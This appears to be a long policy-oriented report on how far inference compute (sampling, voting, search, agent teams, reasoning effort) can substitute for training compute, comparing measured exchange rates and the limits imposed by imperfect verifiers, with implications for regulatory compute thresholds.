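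Before announcing o1, OpenAI trained a version of it further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants could submit 50 solutions per problem. The model generated many candidates for each problem, and a selection program chose 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. This run used the contest's own marking as the verifier instead of a selection program.

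### Majority voting

Many questions have no automatic checker. The simplest substitute is to run the model many times and return the most common final answer. This again takes about k times the compute of a single answer, since counting the votes takes almost none. Voting works because there are usually many ways to get a question wrong, so the wrong answers split the vote. The right answer can therefore win without a majority. If a model gives it 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 15% of the time, a vote over 100 runs is almost always right. On AIME, a vote over 64 runs raised o1's score from 74% to 83%.

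More votes soon stop helping. Bay and Yearick explain that the vote converges on the answer the model gives most often, usually within a few dozen runs. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, extra runs only make the wrong answer more certain to win. Brown and colleagues increased the number of runs from 100 to 10,000 with a small Llama 3 model on mathematics problems. The share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the methods they tried for choosing an answer without a verifier improved at most from 40.50% to 41.41%.

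A second model can score the candidates instead. This requires an extra pass over each answer, but it can pick out the right answer even when a wrong one is more common. OpenAI generated 1,000 answers to each AIME problem, ranked them with a learned scoring function, and reached 93%. This method has limits too, because the scores are only estimates and a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that scores well.

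### Tree search guided by the model

Tree search compares partial answers, whereas sampling and voting compares only finished ones. The model proposes several next steps, a scorer rates the partial answer each one produces, and the program continues from the most promising. If a branch doesn't lead to a solution, the program returns to an earlier one.

The method comes from game-playing programs. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* contrasts IBM's Deep Blue, which searched more than a hundred million chess positions per second by brute force, with DeepMind's AlphaGo. AlphaGo used one neural network to propose moves and another to score the positions they led to, and it beat the best human Go players while examining far fewer positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, combined both jobs in one network but was much weaker without search. The compute needed for search is proportional to the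 number of positions examined, because the network has to run for each one.

Search can use far less compute than repeated sampling. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 1,024 tries on average, so with repeated sampling the model would write about 10,000 steps before it produced a correct solution. If a search method caught every wrong step immediately, the model would need an average of two tries per step, or 20 in all.

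That saving depends entirely on the scorer. In Go, the rules limit the possible moves and determine who won. Written reasoning has vastly more possible next steps, and judging whether a half-finished argument is on the right track can be about as hard as finishing it. Some early results were still encouraging. Epoch AI found that with Tree-of-Thoughts, a method that searches over steps of reasoning, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps examined. But Raschka reports that DeepSeek listed tree search and models that score individual steps among its unsuccessful attempts while developing R1. R1 instead relies on long chains of reasoning. A well-trained model can do some of the search within a single chain by trying an approach, noticing that it fails and going back.

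### Teams of agents

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a program runs it, and the model reads the result and decides what to do next. In a team of agents, many copies of the model work on one job at the same time, often with a lead agent that divides the work. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gained such teams in February 2026.

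Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much inference a team can put into one task. Mathematicians have had a proof since 1995, but nobody had written a complete version that a computer could check. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its model Claude did this in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) adds that the work took dozens of agents, a researcher who gave direction, and about 6 billion output tokens. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. A platform with a shared graph fixed this by linking each statement to the smaller statements that would prove it. Any agent could split a statement further or look up which pieces were ready to work on.

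In November, Anthropic repeated the task without that platform or a researcher's direction, using 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. One lead assigned work to 999 helpers. They claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database, and a grader checked each proof they submitted. The team finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the first project, about 2 billion in total or 2 million per agent. But it started with 47 proved lemmas, a list of 59 milestones and other help from that project, and it used a newer model, so the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of adding agents.

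A team's compute is the total used by all its agents, including what they use to read one another's work and any work they duplicate. Adding agents finishes the job sooner but doesn't reduce the total compute. A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours is equivalent to one agent working for more than three years. Even so, the total can be small compared with training compute. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but a compute-optimal model trained with 10^25 FLOP needs about 5.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Writing 2 billion tokens with it would take about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1/8,000 of its training compute, though the text the agents read would add to this.

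Teams of agents succeed at long jobs because they can check and retry each part separately. If a job has 1,000 parts and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, the whole job will almost never be right without checking. With a reliable checker, the team repeats only the parts that failed and needs about 1,111 attempts in all. Formal mathematics suits this method especially well because a statement can be split cleanly into smaller ones and the proof checker catches every faulty step. The method helps less with jobs that are hard to divide or check.

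### Effort settings on current models

Users of current models can choose how much inference to pay for. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* describes five levels for its recent models, from "low" to "max". The developer sets the level in each request, and the same model writes more or fewer tokens, including the commands it sends to tools. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model skips written reasoning on simple tasks at the lowest level, and there is no limit on how long the reasoning can be at the highest. The second-highest level is meant for tasks that take over 30 minutes and use millions of tokens. OpenAI's reasoning models have a similar setting, which Docker's documentation lists.

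Higher effort settings don't bring proportionate gains. Anthropic tells developers that Fable 5.2 already shows most of its capability at "high", the default, and that "max" often adds only a little more at a higher cost. Testing a model at every effort setting is a poor way to measure everything that inference can add, because it covers only one technique. A user can also run many attempts in parallel or set up a team in which subagents work under a lead agent. Anthropic suggests the low setting for subagents doing simple jobs.

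The best use of a fixed token budget depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter parallel ones that used the same total number of tokens. Parallel attempts helped most on questions about medicine and expert knowledge, where each attempt only produces an answer. They helped least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, such as a software project, and each step builds on earlier ones.

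### What makes inference different as something to regulate

A regulator can ask for a single figure for training compute, but inference compute accumulates with each task for as long as people use the model. At release, the developer doesn't know which effort levels customers will choose or how many agents they will run.

People can also concentrate inference on a few hard problems, which is why Ord thought a single large use might escape detection. Repeated sampling is especially hard to spot because independent attempts don't need to communicate. A user could spread them over several weeks or cloud providers, whereas the chips in a large training run have to work together.

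Finally, inference leaves the parameters unchanged. The file containing the model was the same after the Fermat project as before, so an inspector who examined it would have found no sign of the extra compute. The user keeps only the output, such as the finished proof. Training improves every later answer, but a user who wants the same help with another hard problem has to pay for the inference again.

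Hariri and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability is a property of a whole system, made up of the model, the instructions, the method for choosing an answer, the verifier, the budget and the stopping rule. A limit on training compute covers only the model. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report a curve of performance against inference compute instead of a single score, especially where policy depends on the result.

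## How much training compute can inference compute replace?

To see how much training compute can be replaced with inference compute, researchers need to plot performance against inference compute for several models trained with different amounts of compute. They can then look for points where two models perform equally well, one with more training compute and the other with more inference compute per task.

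### Curves of equal performance

The trade-off between training and inference compute can be plotted with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. A curve of equal performance connects all the combinations that produce the same score. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP scores 70% on a test using 10^14 FLOP per question, and a model trained with 10^25 FLOP needs 10^15.3 FLOP per question to match it. The second model uses one order of magnitude less training compute and 1.3 orders of magnitude more inference compute, so the exchange rate is 1.3. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can't reach 70% with any amount of inference compute, the curve turns vertical by that point, and more inference compute can't replace any more training compute.

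Besides the exchange rate, a developer needs to know how far along the curve it can go before the gains run out. In their 2023 study for Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson called this distance the span. They counted only the part of the curve where saving one order of magnitude of either kind of compute requires less than six additional orders of magnitude of the other.

By Ord's rule of thumb, each order of magnitude of inference compute is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, so saving one order of magnitude of training takes 1/0.7, or about 1.4, orders of magnitude of inference. Ord's full range is 0.5 to 1, which puts the inference needed at between 1 and 2 orders of magnitude.

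The amount of extra inference also depends on the baseline, and authors use different ones. In one of Villalobos and Atkinson's examples, a small programming model matches a model with ten times its training compute by generating many answers. This takes 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference than the larger model uses for one answer, but 3 orders of magnitude more than the small model normally uses, because its answers take less compute. For compute-optimal models, the square-root rule would make the gap between these two counts only half an order of magnitude for each order of magnitude of training compute. The rates below use the larger model's ordinary answer as the baseline unless the text says otherwise.

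### From Hex to language models

An early measurement came from Hex, a game in which two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models using AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a network learns by playing itself and searches ahead before each move. The smallest network had one layer of one neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 copies over the course of training and had the copies for each board size play one another 1,024 times. Jones then used the results to give each copy an Elo rating, a measure of skill used in chess to predict who will win.

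During training, every model used a search of 64 positions per move. Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions for models for the 9 × 9 board. With ten times the training compute, a model could reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the search compute. Fifteen is about 10^1.2, so the exchange rate was about 1.2. The rate stayed the same until the search was down to one position and could not be reduced further.

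Jones had expected compute to be much less effective during play than during training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones suggests this is because a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play in all of them.

The project took about 600 hours on single graphics cards, so Jones could test many combinations of training and search. With leading language models, each new level of training compute would require another training run costing millions of dollars, so most later studies have had to use whatever models companies released.

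Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the Hex experiment and found that the exchange rate between training and search compute depended on how well the models played. Among weak players, saving one order of magnitude of training compute took about 1.6 orders of magnitude more search compute. Among strong players, 1.1 orders of magnitude of search replaced 1.6 of training, or about 0.7 for each one saved. Close to perfect play, one could no longer be traded for the other, because even the largest networks needed a lot of search to play that well.

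For language models they fitted curves to published results, mainly from AlphaCode, a programming system DeepMind described in 2022. If AlphaCode could submit every program it generated, the fitted curve let it save 2 orders of magnitude of training compute for 3 to 4 of inference at small scales, and 4 for 6 when accuracy was almost perfect. If it could submit only ten, it saved 1 for about 1.45, and then more samples stopped helping. Taking all the techniques together, Villalobos and Atkinson expected:

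- **Most language tasks:** 1–2 orders of magnitude of extra inference save about 1 of training. Tasks that need specific facts or very particular skills are an exception.
- **Tasks with sequential reasoning, or that split into easier parts:** 2–3 of inference save about 2 of training.
- **Tasks where checking is cheap and failed attempts do little harm:** 5–6 of inference save 3–4 of training. They had seen this only in programming and formal mathematics.

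They had low confidence in the last estimate. It extends the AlphaCode curve over twice the range of the data, and results from Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, levelled off even when one right answer among all the samples counted as success. They also had too little data to quantify the effect of chain-of-thought reasoning, which is now the main way companies use extra inference.

When Pistillo and Villalobos applied these estimates to legal thresholds in 2025, they treated the middle estimate as the usual case, with an exception only for mathematics and programming. The 2023 study had expected inference compute to replace less training compute in most language tasks. The choice of estimate can change the legal result. On the lower estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 10^25 FLOP, which is the European threshold. On the middle estimate, it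 would perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP, ten times that threshold.

Their worked example also mistakenly describes an increase in inference from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP as three orders of magnitude, when it is four. Their answer, that the model then performs as if trained with 10^26 FLOP, still holds if gains stop after about two orders of magnitude of training compute, as they say gains usually do. They also count the extra inference from the small model's normal level, while the 2023 curves start from the larger model's. By the square-root rule, these two baselines differ tenfold when the saving in training compute is two orders of magnitude.

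### Small models against large ones

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked whether a fixed amount of compute is better spent training a larger model or running a smaller one for longer. They compared Google's PaLM 2-S* with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters, using 500 high-school competition problems from the MATH dataset. The larger model answered each problem once. The smaller model had been fine-tuned to revise its answers and score individual steps, and it used whichever method worked best at each level of difficulty.

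A model with M times as many parameters, trained on the same data, takes M times as much compute both to train and to run. If the smaller model gets the same total, it can multiply its own inference by:

- M + 3(M − 1)/R

Here R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime divided by the number it was trained on. The 3 is the ratio of training compute to inference compute per token. For M = 14, the three values of R in the study give these budgets:

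| Tokens generated ÷ tokens trained on (R) | Inference budget, as a multiple of the small model's normal use |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

The smaller model usually did better than the larger one on easy and medium problems with the largest budget, but only on easy problems with the smallest. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped very little, and the larger model was the better choice. Snell and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of compute are not "1-to-1 exchangeable".

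A training cap doesn't limit total compute, so the relevant result for the loophole is how much inference compute the smaller model needed to match the larger one. On easy and medium problems, 258 times the smaller model's normal inference compute was more than enough. The larger model uses 14 times as much compute per token, so this is about 18 times the compute of one of its answers. The smaller model therefore replaced 1.1 orders of magnitude of training compute with at most 1.3 of inference compute, an exchange rate of at most about 1.1. These figures exclude the compute used to judge each problem's difficulty. Snell and colleagues did this by sampling 2,048 answers per problem, far more than any budget in the table.

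Brown and colleagues found an even better rate with repeated sampling. They compared the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, which Meta trained on the same amount of data, so their training compute differs by a factor of almost nine, or 0.9 orders of magnitude. On formal proofs and two sets of mathematical word problems, the smaller model solved more problems than the larger one for any given amount of inference compute. It made up for the gap in training without extra inference compute, because each attempt used less compute and it could make more of them. On competitive programming, the larger model almost always solved more problems with the same inference compute. These results count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so for the word problems they assume a perfect verifier.

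They also found that the curves for models in the same family had about the same slope when plotted against the log of the number of attempts, and differed mainly in their horizontal position. If that held generally, a weaker model would always need the same multiple of the stronger one's attempts to match it, so the exchange rate would be constant.

A later study, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), found a much larger saving. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters used a search method to beat one 135 times its size on two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Small models could beat large ones with less inference compute and 100 to 1,000 times less total compute for training and inference. Nearly all of the saving was in training compute, because inference on a few hundred problems adds almost nothing to the total. But the large model wrote only one chain of reasoning per problem,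 and a user could have given it extra inference compute too.

*Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports results less favourable to small models. It compared ordinary models with models taught to reason by distillation. The reasoning models did better than ordinary models of the same size, but their answers were 7 to 15 times longer. With equal compute, a larger ordinary model was usually the better choice. On general multiple-choice questions, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters matched a reasoning model with 3 billion and took a fifth of the compute to train. That comparison must refer only to fine-tuning, because pre-training the larger model would take more compute.

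On open-ended mathematics, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters matched the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, with answers roughly seven times as long. If both were pre-trained on the same amount of data, the larger model took 4.7 times as much compute to pre-train. It also uses 4.7 times as much compute per token, so the smaller model's longer answers needed only about 1.5 times as much compute as the larger model's. This gives an exchange rate of about 0.3.

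All these studies took the models as they were. A developer who planned to use the loophole could choose a model to suit it. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out what that model should look like, using 106 small models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. They added a term for the number of samples, k, to the usual scaling law:

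- Loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. For a fixed inference budget, a smaller model can generate more samples. Across eight simple tasks, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more than the standard 20 tokens per parameter. Roberts and colleagues then trained such models, which did better than compute-optimal ones, even after fine-tuning. So a developer under a cap of 10^24 FLOP could probably get more from inference than comparisons between compute-optimal models suggest. But the evidence comes from tiny models, and the forecasts for large ones are extrapolations.

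The formula also gives a reason to expect the exchange rate to worsen. Let t be the part of the loss that more training would remove and s the part that more samples would remove. If t falls in proportion to training compute to the power −a, keeping the loss constant takes a·t/(γ·s) orders of magnitude of extra samples for each order of magnitude of training compute saved. As the developer trains less and samples more, t grows and s shrinks, so each further order of magnitude saved takes more extra samples than the last. Eventually s is too small for extra samples to make up for any further cut in training. Brown and colleagues' parallel curves suggest a constant rate instead. The difference between the two is small for a saving of one order of magnitude but could be enormous for three.

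### Ruiloba Portilla's estimate from public benchmarks

Ruiloba Portilla's August 2026 study is the most recent of these measurements, and it includes commercial reasoning models. It combines Epoch AI's published estimates of training compute with data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes their benchmark scores and the number of tokens each one generated.

The main comparison used four benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, the 2025 AIME, a test of reasoning over long documents, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models into bands of training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide, and divided the runs in each band into eight ranges by tokens used. The average of the ten best scores in each range gave one point on a curve. For GPQA-Diamond, Ruiloba Portilla then estimated how many tokens the models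 in each band needed to reach 70%.

Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports this as an exchange rate of 1.4. But 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4, or 10^1.16, so the rate is about 1.2. A rate of 1.4 would mean a factor of 25, or about 2.8 million tokens. The appendix derives the 1.4 from these same token counts, so the figure appears to be an arithmetic error. It happens to match Ord's rule of thumb almost exactly, but the corrected rate makes inference a slightly better substitute for training than Ord assumed.

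On the long-document test, models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as those trained with 10^24 to 10^25, which is a rate of about 1.

A developer may not be able to replace training compute with inference compute repeatedly at the rate the GPQA figure implies. The token counts appear to be totals for a full run of the benchmark's 198 questions. If each model answered every question once, the larger models used about 560 tokens per question, which is a short explanation, and the smaller ones used about 8,100, which is normal for a reasoning model. So the comparison is probably between large models that answered almost immediately and small ones that reasoned first.

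Other evidence fits this reading. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that, on GPQA and two mathematics tests, reasoning improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, and *Scale or Reason?* found that reasoning made answers 7 to 15 times longer. Together these would produce almost exactly the trade seen on GPQA. A developer can switch a model from answering immediately to reasoning first only once, so replacing another factor of ten in training compute would require something else, such as longer reasoning or repeated sampling, and could take much more inference compute.

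The training figures are also uncertain, since those for most closed models are estimates made by outsiders. With uncertainty bands half an order of magnitude wide, the two groups' training compute could differ by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. That alone would put the exchange rate anywhere between 0.8 and 2.3.

The models also come from different years, and newer ones scored higher with the same number of tokens. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. If the smaller models were a year newer on average, better algorithms would account for 0.3 to 0.8 of the one order of magnitude that inference seems to have saved. The figure also comes from one benchmark at one score, and Ruiloba Portilla warns that the data are too sparse to show whether the rate is changing.

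A second comparison avoids some of these problems. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and users can adjust how much each one reasons. Epoch AI estimates their training compute at 5.49 × 10^23 and 4.94 × 10^24 FLOP, a ninefold difference. Ruiloba Portilla compared them at low and high reasoning effort and found that the larger model scored higher at any given number of tokens.

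The benefit of extra tokens varied widely between benchmarks. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests conversations with simulated customers, the smaller model gained more. The slopes are rough estimates, since each line has only two points, but they don't fit the parallel curves that Brown and colleagues found. The study compares the slopes but doesn't convert them into an exchange rate.

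### From tokens to FLOP

Ruiloba Portilla's rates are in tokens, and a token from a small model takes less compute than one from a large model. Inference compute is 2N times the number of tokens, where N is the number of parameters. The small model's extra compute is therefore the ratio of its token count to the large model's, divided by the ratio of the large model's parameter count to its own.

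Under the square-root rule, a compute-optimal model with a tenth of the training compute uses about a third (1/√10) as much compute per token. Generating 14.4 times as many tokens on GPQA therefore takes only about 4.5 times as much compute. The exchange rate falls from 1.2 when measured in tokens to 0.7 when measured in FLOP. Even the mistaken rate of 1.4 would fall to 0.9.

Real models can differ a lot from this rule. For each token, gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion of its parameters and gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion. The larger model was trained with nine times as much compute but uses only 1.4 times as much per token. At that ratio, 14.4 times as many tokens would take about 10 times as much compute, for a rate of 1.0. A fair range for the GPQA result is therefore 0.7 to 1.0, before accounting for the other uncertainties.

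The same two models show how unreliable estimates of training compute can be. Under the 6ND formula, the estimate for gpt-oss-120b implies that it processed about 160 trillion tokens in training, more than ten times as many as Llama 3. Either post-training used a great deal of compute or the estimate is too high.

Counting only output tokens also omits the compute a model uses to read its input. That compute is small on GPQA, where the questions are short, but it could be most of the total on the long-document test, so the conversion for that test is much less reliable.

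### The measurements side by side

The table gives training compute saved and inference compute added in orders of magnitude. The last four rows and the row for Snell and colleagues involve the conversions described above.

| Study | Task | Training saved | Inference added | Exchange rate in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Most language tasks | about 1 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
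| Epoch AI, 2023 | Sequential reasoning | about 2 | 2–3 | 1–1.5 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Answers that are cheap to check | 3–4 | 5–6 | about 1.5–1.7 |
| Snell and colleagues | Easy and medium competition mathematics | 1.1 | at most 1.3 | at most 1.1 |
| Brown and colleagues | Formal proofs and word problems, with a perfect verifier | 0.9 | none | zero or below |
| *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* | Two mathematics tests | 2–3 | none | zero or below |
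| *Scale or Reason?* | Open-ended mathematics | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ruiloba Portilla | GPQA-Diamond at 70% | about 1 | 0.7–1.0 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Long documents | about 1 | 0.5–0.8 | 0.5–0.8 |

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* simplifies the 2023 results to an exchange rate of one for one and compares this with how companies divide their compute. At an exchange rate of r, a company that wants to minimise its total compute should use r times as much for training as for all its users' inference. OpenAI's chief executive had said that its models produced about 100 billion tokens a day, which implied that a year of inference took roughly as much compute as training a leading model. This is consistent with a rate near one, but it is weak evidence, because by the same formula any rate between 0.1 and 10 would keep the two totals within a factor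 of ten of each other.

The low rates in the table call for caution, partly because they come from mathematics, where answers are easy to mark. In Snell and colleagues' study and the one with the 405-billion-parameter model, the larger model also got no extra inference compute. That comparison is suitable for assessing a cap on training compute, but not a threshold meant to identify the strongest models. The rates will also change as methods improve. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly.

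### Ord's example against the measured rates

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP when it is given 10,000 times its usual inference compute. By the square-root rule, the larger model uses about 32 times as much compute per token as the smaller one. The smaller model would therefore use about 300 times as much compute as the larger one uses for an ordinary answer. At that rate, replacing three orders of magnitude of training compute takes 2.5 orders of magnitude of inference compute, or about 0.8 for each order of magnitude replaced.

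This rate is plausible, since it is within the range for GPQA and higher than the rates in several of the mathematics studies. If a developer could repeat the GPQA trade three times, it would need only about 3,000 times as many tokens as the larger model. But Ord's rule of thumb is not independent support, because Ord derived it from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson. Ord also said it holds "on the current margins", whereas the example extends it over four orders of magnitude of inference.

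The limited range over which inference can replace training compute is a bigger problem for the example. Villalobos and Atkinson expected gains on most language tasks to stop at about one order of magnitude of training compute, which would leave Ord's model at the level of 10^25 FLOP. With sequential reasoning they expected about two orders of magnitude, or 10^26, which 10,000 times the usual inference would barely reach. They expected a saving of three or more orders of magnitude only on tasks where answers are easy to check. At the rate they estimated for those tasks, reaching 10^27 would take between one million and three million times the small model's usual inference, and 10,000 times would still only reach about 10^26. In October 2025 Ord also wrote that gains often plateau after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude.

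These spans start from models that answered immediately. A reasoning model that already writes 8,000 tokens per question has used up part of the span, and 10,000 times its usual inference would be 80 million tokens per question. None of the studies in the table tested a reasoning model on close to that many tokens.

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by Brown and colleagues. They used the smaller Llama 3 model, which was trained with 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, close to Ord's figure, and sampled it 10,000 times per problem. On all four problem sets they tested, it solved more problems than GPT-4o did in a single attempt. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's training compute, but it was almost certainly much larger. For the proofs and programming problems, a checker could pick out the right answers. The harder word problems had no such checker, and the selection methods that Brown and colleagues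 tried chose a wrong answer more than half the time.

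## On which tasks does the substitution work, and where does it stop?

Brown and colleagues found that a small Llama model wrote at least one right answer to nearly every mathematics problem, but without a checker they could pick it out less than half the time. Poor checking is one reason extra inference compute stops helping. In other cases the model never writes the right answer, or a long chain of reasoning goes wrong and the extra tokens make the result worse. Which of these happens depends largely on the task, so the loophole is wider for some tasks than for others.

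### When the model never finds the answer

Bay and Yearick prove that sampling can solve only the problems that the model has some chance of solving. In practice, users stop well before that limit because the hardest problems take too many tries. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed Brown and colleagues' data on 128 mathematics problems and found 44 that the small Llama 3 model almost never solved. But the model solved all but two of the 128 within 10,000 tries, so most of the 44 were extremely hard for it, not impossible.

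Using several small models together doesn't help much. Iyengar compared Llama's success rate on each problem with that of Gemma-7B, a Google model of similar size, and found a correlation of 0.80, meaning the two models mostly had trouble with the same problems.

A small model may lack some abilities altogether. Ruiloba Portilla cites research that found a critical size below which a model can't learn rare and complex tasks, even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up its capacity. Extra reasoning can combine skills a model has, but it can't recover a fact that training never stored in the parameters. The model would have to look the fact up with a tool.

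### When the checker accepts wrong answers

Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in every 1,000 tries, and its verifier accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. In 100,000 tries, the model writes about 100 right answers and 99,900 wrong ones, and the verifier accepts all the right ones and about 999 of the wrong ones. A user who submits one of the accepted answers has a 9% chance of being right. Another 100,000 tries wouldn't improve that chance, because they would produce right and wrong answers in the same ratio.

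Iyengar gives an exact formula for this. If a is the chance that a single try is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, then:

- Chance of submitting a right answer after N tries = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor is the chance that the verifier has accepted anything, which approaches 1 as N grows, so the result can't rise above a/s. The table applies the formula to the same problem with three verifiers.

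| Tries | Accepts no wrong answers | Accepts 0.01% of wrong answers | Accepts 1% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 61% | 9% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 91% | 9% |

With ten tries, the verifiers look equally good, so a small experiment wouldn't reveal the problem. The ceiling is above 50% only if the verifier accepts wrong answers less often than the model writes correct ones. The loophole is therefore harder to use, because a model with less training usually writes correct answers less often and so needs a more accurate verifier.

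*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found such ceilings in programming. The researchers had models write many solutions to simple tasks, accepted those that passed a standard set of tests, and then tested the accepted programs much more thoroughly. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. For some models, an accepted program was less likely to be right than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so even unlimited sampling couldn't close the gap. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, no more than five tries were worthwhile for any of the four models compared. Easy tasks are solved in the first few tries, and programs that pass on the remaining, harder tasks are more likely to be wrong.

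Those models are now old and the tests were thin, but later work has found the same weakness. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked software maintainers to review agents' code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. METR doesn't consider this a fundamental limit, since the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Brown and colleagues relied on the same kind of tests when they reported a rise from 15.9% to 56% on SWE-bench Lite.

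Adding more checks helps only if the checks make different mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test fooled at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote among judges lowers the ceiling if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones, which happened on the mathematics test but not on GPQA. *Verification Trap* (2026) reports a similar result for programming tasks that contain a false premise, where a selector used model-written tests to choose among 64 programs. On one benchmark, going from 5 to 30 tests barely changed how often the selector chose a wrong program when a right one was available, and on another it helped only modestly.

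### When longer reasoning makes the answer worse

A single chain of reasoning builds on everything the model has already written, whereas repeated sampling starts afresh with each sample. If each step in a chain has a 1% chance of introducing an error that the model never corrects, a 100-step chain has a 37% chance of containing no such errors, and a 500-step chain has less than a 1% chance.

A model can also lose track of what matters in the question. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy and tested nine reasoning models on them:

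- **Counting:** The question mentioned two things, such as an apple and an orange, then added up to five irrelevant statements about probability or pieces of code, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to 85–90% when the distractions were mathematical and about 80% when they were code. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and with the code it improved as it reasoned for longer.
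- **Prediction:** The models estimated students' grades from other information about them. Longer reasoning led them to rely on details that seemed relevant but weren't. Giving them a few solved examples largely fixed this.
- **Logic puzzles:** The models had to combine many clues about who sits where and likes what. All of them did worse with longer reasoning.

In the counting tasks, the largest drop was in DeepSeek-R1's accuracy, which fell from 70% to 30% with five mathematical distractions. The drop appeared when the researchers sampled five answers per question and compared the shorter with the longer, but not when they asked R1 for set amounts of reasoning. A model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong, so the first comparison doesn't show that length caused the errors. Accuracy also stayed high on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, which is why the researchers had to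 design new tasks.

The evidence on 2026 models is indirect. McFadyen and colleagues capped each model call at 16,000 reasoning tokens because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They kept their correct answers on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks. The main results can't show a decline, because a correct submission counts as a success for the rest of the run even if the model later changes it.

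Vaughan (2026) reports that on SWE-Marathon, a set of very long programming tasks, 8.3% of runs in the top fifth by token use passed, compared with 11.3% in the bottom fifth. Agents with high token counts were typically stuck repeating failed attempts. This correlation doesn't show that using more tokens lowers the pass rate, because harder tasks take more tokens and fail more often.

Longer reasoning can still make results worse, but users can avoid this by running several shorter attempts, or by having the model summarise its progress and start again from the summary. But models don't yet seem to gain much from repetition itself. When models played a complex board game repeatedly, Epoch AI saw little evidence that they learned from experience (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Extra attempts help mainly by giving a checker more answers to choose from.

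### Computer-checked mathematics

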